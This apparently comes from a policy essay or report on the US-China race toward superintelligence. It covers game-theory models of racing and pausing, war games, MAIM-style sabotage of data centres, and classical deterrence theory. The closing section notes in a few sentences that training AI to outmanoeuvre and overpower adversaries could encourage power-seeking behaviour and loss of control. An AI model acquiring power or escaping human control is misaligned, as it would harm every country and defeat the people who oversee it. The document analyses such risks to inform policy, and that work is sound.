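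The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long stretch of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when each side must guess what the other can do. A faster and more transparent race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads developers to neglect safety and could convince a state that its deterrent is about to fail. Kreps's argument depends on the race being transparent, but competitors in a close race have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

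Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that either superpower would start a war. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. They also worry that an AI race would aggravate the dispute over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips. That could lead to a war over AI even if neither country had decided to attack a data centre.

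These arguments mostly concern open war. Mueller notes that a large military strike would be obvious, whereas cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain secret. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear punishment, so the nuclear weapons that deter a missile strike may do little to deter hacking.

### When states would hold back

Several researchers have used game theory to work out when two countries would race and when they would restrain themselves. In most of their models, the players cannot attack each other. The models are still relevant because a state has less reason to attack a rival that is willing to slow down.

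*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the simplest version, in which two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

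Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the increase is 20. The table shows the results for one value of c below 20 and one above it.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
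| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by holding back. When c is 30, each does better by accelerating only if its rival accelerates too. Restraint is then stable if each side trusts the other to hold back, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

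Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same. They argue that the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous, because a rival that understood the stakes might go to war. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

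Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable if the baseline pace earns a country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI seemed far away. If it broke down later, a preventive attack would also be most tempting then.

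### Why a greater disaster may not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion. Its title refers to deploying AGI before a rival does, and neither player can attack the other. The paper contrasts the race to AGI with a nuclear first strike, for which, as explained earlier, the prize has to exceed

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance of success. If the cost of acting, I, is 1 and the damage from retaliation, D, is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 when π is 50%, and more than 910 when π is 10%. A more destructive retaliation raises the threshold, which is how nuclear deterrence works.

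For AGI, π is the chance that the developer keeps control, and D is a disaster that strikes everyone. A state that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. A state that lets its rival deploy first gets none of the prize but still faces the disaster, so it can expect −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. That threshold is twice I when π is 50% and ten times I when π is 10%.

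Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds a higher threshold, given by the same formula as in the nuclear case. The paper calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If π is 50% and the prize is worth 50, a state can expect to lose 26 if it deploys, 50 if it lets its rival deploy instead, and nothing if neither deploys. A larger disaster widens this region without making either state more cautious. The paper therefore predicts that a limited AI accident, even a frightening one, would not stop the race unless governments changed the incentives in response.

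States that trust their own engineers more than their rival's have an even stronger motive to deploy first. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50% chance of keeping control of its AI and its rival has only a 40% chance. With the same costs, it would rather deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing, because it thinks its rival is more likely to cause a disaster.

All of this assumes that if one state waits, the other will go ahead. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries can avoid the disaster by going slowly, so the prospect of a larger disaster does encourage restraint. *Strategic Preemption* says the results differ because their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the paper describes a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but the United States and China can still negotiate, and neither is certain that the other will deploy a dangerous system.

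Adding sabotage would also change the result. In the example with a prize of 50, a state that could reliably stop its rival at a loss of less than 26 would rather do that than deploy its own AI. Under the assumptions that make the race look unstoppable, states therefore also have a motive to attack.

The paper's proposed remedies include sharing the benefits of AGI. With these numbers, the state that came second would have to receive 49.5% of the benefits for the first to wait as long as would be best for both. Monitoring would help early on by showing each side that the other was far from AGI. Later, it could make things worse, because a state that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own or attack.

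### When a pause would serve each state's interests

*Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for both outcomes. In this paper, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between racing and pausing. A safe victory is worth 1, and loss of control costs everyone C. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the authors take from surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

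| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Both race if C is below | A pause needs trust if C is between | Each pauses regardless if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Low | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all | Moderate | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 70% as large | Low | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

A government that expects loss of control to mean extinction might put C far above 9 and pause on its own, while one that expects a damaging but manageable accident might put C below 1 and race. A pause is easier when states are less certain who can build superintelligence, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning.

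The result changes when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win nine times out of ten, and the other assumptions in the table's first row hold, it pauses once C is above about 1, whatever its rival does. The rival pauses only once C is above about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival keeps racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". In their model, the leader can't interfere with its rival, but a real leader might consider sabotage, which would again make the stronger state the attacker.

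Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see loss of control over AI as more harmful. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Much of their evidence is from 2023, including open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend in Washington is less clear than they suggest.

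*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game where sabotage is one of the choices. The basic game is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and of pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, as does repeating the game, although repetition often helps players cooperate in other games. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

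This picture is less hopeful than MAIM's, because the states carry out the sabotage and end up poorer, while MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to prevent the race. It also depends on sabotage being worthwhile for the state that commits it, which would no longer be true if the risk of nuclear retaliation were high enough.

These models are useful for working out what follows from a belief. In them, for example, fear of a disaster restrains a state only if its own restraint makes the disaster less likely. They cannot give the probability of an attack, because the researchers chose the payoffs instead of estimating them from what governments have done. They also treat each country as a single player, which leaves out elections, rival ministries and companies with their own interests.

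### What war games have shown

In games that simulate AI competition, people playing governments attack AI projects fairly often. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers have become more concerned about this. They observed that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it, and made relations between the players less stable. Secret sabotage was common in the few exercises that Abecassis has seen, though it never halted AI development.

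RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study preventive attacks. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game examines when competitors would turn to cyberattacks or military force, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND describes its findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they do not measure how often governments would attack. An earlier RAND game, Tsunami, dealt more broadly with how national leaders might handle AGI (RAND, *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025).

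A war game's designers can also decide in advance whether an attack happens. For the seven *Infinite Potential* games about social unrest, RAND researchers wrote a Chinese attack on American AI infrastructure into the scenario. The games are therefore evidence of how American officials might respond to such an attack, but not of whether China would launch one.

Even when players are free to choose, a game about AGI removes one of the main restraints that Rendall and colleagues identify, which is that real leaders may not believe superintelligence is coming. Players usually accept that premise from the start. They also know that nobody will die if they misjudge the risk of nuclear war. Both differences probably make attacks more common in games than they would be in reality, though a real government under pressure for months might also do things that no player would try in a game lasting an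 afternoon.

Crisis simulations can reveal misunderstandings. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door simulation of a US-China crisis in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Similarly, a government might move its most important AI models to a protected site so that it would not have to react hastily to a threat, and its rival might conclude that it was preparing to strike.

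## How the proposals compare with classical deterrence theory

MAIM, pressure from a coalition, and a moratorium backed by force are meant to stop states from building dangerous AI, while resilience and restraint are meant to keep states from attacking each other over it.

| Proposal | Act to be prevented | Threat or promise | When a government carries it out | What someone must observe | What discourages striking first |
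|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A bid for superintelligence, especially an intelligence recursion | Sabotage, rising to attacks on data centres | Before the project succeeds | A rival's progress in automating AI research | Inspections, an agreed escalation ladder and fear of retaliation |
| Moratorium backed by force (the MIRI draft) | Large training runs, undeclared chip clusters and banned research | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force; access to chips for states that comply | After evidence of a violation, perhaps years before superintelligence | Chips, training runs and researchers | Inspections, and a public statement of what would end an attack |
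| Coalition pressure | Automated AI research outside a shared framework | Economic restrictions, rising to missile strikes; a share in controlling the technology | After a state refuses to join or starts such research alone | AI research in every leading state | A vote to shut down dangerous projects without an attack |
| Resilience | Attacks on AI projects, and harm from the misuse of AI | A pledge not to attack, and retaliation against anyone who does | After an attack | Who attacked, and how far rivals have got | The attack would probably fail and bring retaliation |
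| Restraint | A preventive attack by a frightened rival | A promise not to use AI to dominate others | For as long as one state has the power to dominate | The stronger state's laws, AI systems and chips | The rival expects to be left alone |

Under both nuclear deterrence and the resilience proposals, the threatened response comes after an attack, which the victim would almost certainly notice. MAIM, the moratorium and the coalition would require governments to act earlier, based on evidence of what a rival was building.

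### Stopping a project that has already begun

Schelling noted that a threat against any activity already under way has much in common with compellence. The leading AI companies are already automating parts of their research, so his point would apply to a threat against this work.

He also thought some activities are easier to forbid than others. A government told to stop its spy flights knows it must ground the planes. A demand to end subversion is vaguer, because subversion is complex and hard to observe. Training runs above a fixed limit are like spy flights in this respect, which favours the MIRI draft. The gradual automation of research is more like subversion, because a government that wanted to stop it would have to specify which AI agents, experiments and chips its rival must shut down.

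The Cuban missile crisis shows how a government's position changes when deterrence fails. The United States had warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive weapons in Cuba, but it did so anyway. The Soviet Union could then leave the missiles in place, and President Kennedy had to make the next move. He sent the navy to intercept ships bound for Cuba, which gave Moscow about two days to decide whether to seek a confrontation. A government that discovered a rival's recursion would also have to make the next move. The rival's AI might keep improving during negotiations, which would give the rival a reason to prolong them.

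A compellent demand must be one that the opponent can meet in time. Schelling noted that if compliance means good behaviour over a long period, the threat must be repeatable or backed by a pledge or hostage. A company can halt a training run within minutes, but its government might need months to show that the work had not resumed elsewhere. Inspections could provide that evidence, and chips held in a third country, as in the escrow that Patell and Guest consider, could serve as the hostage.

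Slow pressure avoids some of these difficulties. Schelling pointed out that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because cutting off the water and electricity works almost as well. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. France depended on those supplies, so it withdrew its troops.

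Withholding AI chips is the nearest equivalent. It leaves the next violent step to the other side, and the state withholding them can keep doing so for years. But it works only on countries that depend on imported chips, and it would have little effect on a recursion that needed no new chips.

Schelling also described how a defender can make a threat convincing after the forbidden act has begun. Strong resistance at the start of a slow conquest may persuade the attacker to give up, but the defender has no such chance if the act is over at once. MAIM's escalation ladder likewise relies on the other side having time to reconsider. Minor sabotage could show a government that its rivals were serious, but the government would have to recognise the sabotage, understand the demand and order companies to stop before the recursion was complete.

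### Force, coercion and assurance

Sabotage can disable a project whether or not its owner gives in. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, calls this kind of action brute force and distinguishes it from coercion, which uses the fear of future harm to change what an opponent does. Prisons can serve either purpose. A prison system meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by locking many of them up, while one meant to frighten people out of committing crimes succeeds when it has few people to lock up.

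MAIM's supporters hope that few states will attempt a recursion, so that few projects will have to be disabled. If states attempted one anyway and their rivals kept stopping them by force, MAIM would have failed as deterrence. The world might still avoid superintelligence, but only through repeated attacks between nuclear powers.

Brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation. Sabotage can ruin a training run, but it cannot by itself make a government let in inspectors or explain its research. The government would also have to believe that cooperating will spare it further harm. The two sides can strike that kind of bargain only if their interests are not completely opposed. The United States and China have some room to bargain because both have reason to avoid losing control of AI. They would have almost no room if each believed that any lead by the other would mean its own ruin.

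An attack may hurt people other than those who decide whether to give in. Schelling wrote that the bombing of London in 1940 terrified ordinary people but that, for Churchill, it mainly made the country less efficient. Sabotage might similarly frighten a company's investors while its government treated the damage as a delay and paid for repairs.

The proposals differ clearly in how they meet Schelling's requirement that every threat carry an assurance. Under the MIRI draft, an attacking state would announce what would make it stop. Restraint consists almost entirely of assurance and has little to stop a rival driven by ambition rather than fear. MAIM implicitly assures states that they may use AI for ordinary purposes if they do not seek dominance.

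In ordinary deterrence, such an assurance becomes more believable with each day that passes without an attack. Under MAIM, however, intelligence agencies would continually break into AI companies to monitor them and prepare sabotage. A company that kept finding foreign malware in its data centres would have little evidence that restraint was protecting it. States could strengthen the assurance by agreeing which kinds of spying they would tolerate, but they would still struggle to tell malware that only monitors systems from malware that can also sabotage them.

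### Threats that leave something to chance

A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still frighten an opponent by doing something that might lead to one. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together near a crevasse. Neither could credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one could intimidate the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip.

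The same reasoning could make MAIM's threats more believable. Suppose that a government would lose 100 if a rival dominated it, and that each side would lose 1,000 in a war. The government would not choose certain war to avoid domination, but it might carry out sabotage that had a 5% chance of starting a war, because its expected loss would be only 50.

The rival would face the same expected cost of 50 if it carried on and provoked the attack, so it would stop if finishing the project were worth less than 50 to it. If the project were worth 100, the saboteur would have to raise the risk of war above 10% to deter the rival, and the saboteur's own expected loss would then be greater than the cost of being dominated. A shared risk therefore mainly helps the side with more at stake, and in a race for superintelligence both sides may believe that everything is at stake.

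History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* objects that this method of making a threat credible leaves disaster to chance. The risk also grows with repeated attacks. If each attack has a 5% chance of starting a war, five attacks have about a 23% chance of starting one.

AI that recursively improves itself might itself endanger both rivals, because losing control of it would harm every country. But while Soviet and American leaders both knew what a nuclear war would do, governments disagree about how close they are to losing control of AI. A government that thinks its engineers can control superintelligence will not be deterred by that risk, and it may not see why its rival is alarmed.

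### Weapons that tempt both sides to strike

In 1958 the United States was planning to station Thor and Jupiter nuclear missiles in Europe. Wohlstetter warned that the missiles would be close enough to hit Soviet forces by surprise but too poorly protected to survive a Soviet attack and retaliate. Moscow might therefore reasonably conclude that they were meant for a first strike, and they would be more likely to provoke a war than to deter one.

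A hidden flaw in a rival's data centre has some of the same drawbacks as a weapon. A government can exploit the flaw only until the rival finds and fixes it, so a government that expects to lose its access has a reason to attack soon. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it may think an attack is imminent. MAIM's threats would be safer if they relied on several methods that a government could hold in reserve without expecting to lose them, instead of a single flaw that the rival might suddenly fix.

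Wohlstetter compared the most dangerous arrangement to a gun duel in a Western. Each side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate by striking first, so waiting would be extremely risky. Whether MAIM would create this danger depends on where each state keeps its means of striking back. A country whose data centres are sabotaged may still have its hackers, spies and missiles. But as AI takes over more of the hacking, those data centres may also run the systems that would carry out a counterattack. Disabling them could then cripple both the country's AI research and its cyber forces.

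States could avoid this by protecting the computers needed for defence and retaliation while leaving the largest training centres exposed. This would provide some of the survivability Mazarr wants and keep the vulnerability that MAIM requires. But a government could also use the protected computers for research, so its rival would want to check how many there were and what they were used for.

Barnett and Scher suggest that states could make a standoff based on sabotage more stable by reducing their AI capabilities and infrastructure, so that a breakout would take longer. Each side would then risk less by waiting for better evidence before sabotaging the other. Both sides would also have to give up some useful AI, which makes this version of MAIM more like a moratorium.

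Wohlstetter warned that spreading bombers over more bases protected them only up to a point, because a new base cost far more than the extra weapon needed to destroy it. An AI developer that splits its training among ten sites forces an enemy to use more missiles, but a cyberattack may disable all ten with little extra effort if they share software. The sites therefore also need different equipment and separate controls, which would make the project more expensive to run.

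Wohlstetter's account of arms control raises a problem for the MIRI draft. If an agreement left both sides with small, vulnerable forces, one side could gain an overwhelming advantage by hiding a few weapons, and no inspection system would be good enough. Inspectors would have less of a burden if forces were better protected. Similarly, if two countries openly train AI on 100,000 chips each, a secret cluster of 1,000 adds only 1% to one side's total. If both have stopped training advanced AI, the same cluster might put the country that cheated in the lead. Secure nuclear forces would give the other country some protection, but not against an AI that nobody could control.

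He also praised a procedure that gave leaders more time. American bombers that took off after an ambiguous warning would turn back unless they received a further order to attack, so they would come home from a false alarm even if the radio failed. With AI, a government would similarly do better to begin with steps it could reverse, such as a temporary shutdown through a switch that both sides had agreed on, because it could not call back a missile or repair a rival's ruined chips if the warning proved false.

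### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to protect itself may still make its neighbours less safe, and they may arm in response. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed when this problem, known as the security dilemma, is most severe. *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, adambrown.info's notes on his article, explains that the severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The dilemma is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and the preparations look the same. Two peaceful states are safest when defence has the advantage and each can see that the other is only defending itself.

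Beliefs about the advantage of moving first can matter as much as the facts. Before 1914, European governments expected the next war to be short and to favour whoever attacked quickly, so they looked for allies in advance and felt great pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an enormous advantage, but the war had already begun. A false belief that a lead in AI would be decisive could put states under similar pressure.

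AI seems close to Jervis's most dangerous case. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help its owner fix them or exploit them, and outsiders may not know which the owner is doing. A government could show a defensive purpose by promptly sharing the fixes, including with its rivals, though it would lose some opportunities for spying. MAIM's proponents also believe that data centres are easier to attack than to protect, and want states to keep it that way.

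Supporters of the proposals can appeal to Jervis's unusual application of his theory to nuclear weapons. He argued that neither superpower could protect its cities, yet both could be fairly secure because an attacker would be destroyed in return. The proposed ban on fortifying data centres follows the same logic as the ABM Treaty.

But data centres are more tempting to strike than cities. Destroying Moscow would have done little to stop Soviet submarines from firing, so the United States had no military reason to attack it first. Destroying a data centre weakens the rival's AI programme, which is what a government frightened by that programme wants. The superpowers protected their weapons and left their people exposed. MAIM would leave data centres exposed, and they have more in common with weapons than cities do.

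Fortification can still be dangerous. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister said that once his country had fortified its western border, France would be unable to enter German territory and the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies. Although the forts were no use for invading anyone, they could free Germany to act elsewhere. A rival might see a bunker full of AI chips as a similar threat.

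States have occasionally agreed to leave valuable positions unfortified. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet of large warships three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. The aim was to leave each country strong enough to defend its home waters but too weak to attack the other's. A ban on hardened data centres would be easier to accept if it came with a similar concession, such as limits on the weapons that threaten them. Relying on such a bargain is risky, however. Japan later abandoned the naval limits and conquered the Philippines in 1941–42.

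### Whether MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction

Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" because its stability would have to come from a constant readiness to strike first. In his view, peace held during the Cold War because each superpower had forces that could survive a first strike and deliver a devastating response. Both experimented with weapons and doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, but their senior leaders recognised that a large attack would be futile.

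According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the threat of mutual destruction eventually led the United States and the Soviet Union to give pre-emption a smaller role in their war plans.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives two accounts of the nuclear precedent. In one passage, Hendrycks and colleagues write that nuclear rivals concluded that attacking first could lead to their own destruction, which is the usual explanation of MAD. In another, nations came to accept that a bold bid for dominance risked provoking a pre-emptive strike. The second account fits MAIM better, but it describes the danger that secure second-strike forces were meant to reduce.

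Wildeford and Delaney had raised a related objection, arguing that MAIM would lack two things that helped MAD work: reliable retaliation and a clear way to identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025, before Mazarr published his essay, that MAIM needs neither, since states would act before a dangerous project succeeded and could do so anonymously.

They therefore think critics are wrong to ask whether MAIM has secure second strikes or overwhelming arsenals. They present the comparison with MAD as a teaching aid and say their argument rests on the particular features of AI. They add that MAD has worked even though its assumptions have not fit reality perfectly, and they intend MAIM only as a stopgap.

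If Mazarr is right about where stability comes from, states should protect their AI projects and their means of retaliation, give up the ban on hardening, and stop treating readiness to sabotage as a source of safety. This would reduce the temptation to attack, but it is safe only if AI progresses as gradually as he expects and stays under control.

If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the absence of a second strike is no objection to MAIM, but the long nuclear peace is not evidence for it either. People would have to judge MAIM by whether governments can detect a recursion, stop it and avoid a war afterwards. Attacks on nuclear programmes, including those on Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite, would be better precedents. Those attacks damaged and delayed the programmes but did not produce a stable settlement.

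The claim that MAIM can work without attribution is only partly convincing. MAIM could start with anonymous sabotage, but an anonymous attacker cannot negotiate, promise to stop or demand inspections, so states would need to identify themselves to turn sabotage into an agreement.

The claim about retaliation also leaves out the risk that the attacked country will retaliate, even if the saboteur has no need to. The saboteur's main protection against a large-scale response would be its own nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe MAIM as a vulnerability that exists alongside MAD rather than replacing it.

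A country can most safely sabotage a rival's AI development while its own nuclear forces are secure, but that is also when it has least reason to fear domination. If the rival's AI begins to threaten those forces, the country will have a much stronger motive to attack but much less protection from the consequences. The two theories are therefore linked in practice, because measures that keep nuclear forces survivable would make a government less desperate to use sabotage and make war less likely if it did.

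### Deterrence compared with an unrestricted race

Even if deterrence carries serious risks, it may still be better than the alternative. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare deterrence with a race in which countries put speed ahead of safety. They argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interests, because it increases the risks of war, misuse and loss of control. The winner might also fail to gain a decisive advantage. An intelligence explosion could put one country far ahead, but its government would not dominate other countries if it lost control of the AI.

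Two sets of payoffs illustrate the argument, and the ranking of the numbers is meant to matter more than their exact size.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs as supporters of racing see them | Payoffs after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for it, 0 for the other | 3 for it, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

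The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. With the revised payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if the other holds back. But racing is still the better choice if the other races, so any doubt about the other's intentions favours racing.

Deterrence could lead a country to choose restraint over racing. If the country is 80% confident that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 2.4 on average and racing is worth 2.6, so an expected penalty of more than 0.2 for racing would make restraint the better choice. A penalty this small is enough only because the revised payoffs make winning no better than mutual restraint. A government that still expected to dominate the world by winning would need a much stronger reason to stop.

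Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as one way to keep rivals from racing and to gain time for safety research. They do not expect it to halt AI development permanently, because better algorithms, better chips and dispersed training would eventually let developers advance AI without the large data centres that MAIM's threats depend on.

They also worry that deterrence could become more dangerous as AI projects become more secure. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a government could stop a rival only with missiles. It might then attack the wrong data centre because the rival had hidden its most advanced work, and the attack could lead to nuclear war.

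Deterrence could make AI safer or more dangerous. Slower development would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems. But governments might train their AI to outmanoeuvre and overpower foreign adversaries, which could encourage power-seeking behaviour that makes AI hard to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that governments would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so they are unsure how much deterrence would add to this risk.

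They do not claim to know whether deterrence or racing is more likely to cause a nuclear war. Their case for deterrence is strongest when a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems close and governments have few other ways to prevent it. Otherwise they prefer international cooperation, with verification and penalties strong enough to deter cheating. Governments would have to arrange this while they could still pressure each other without missile strikes, which may not be for long if AI makes data centres much harder to hack.
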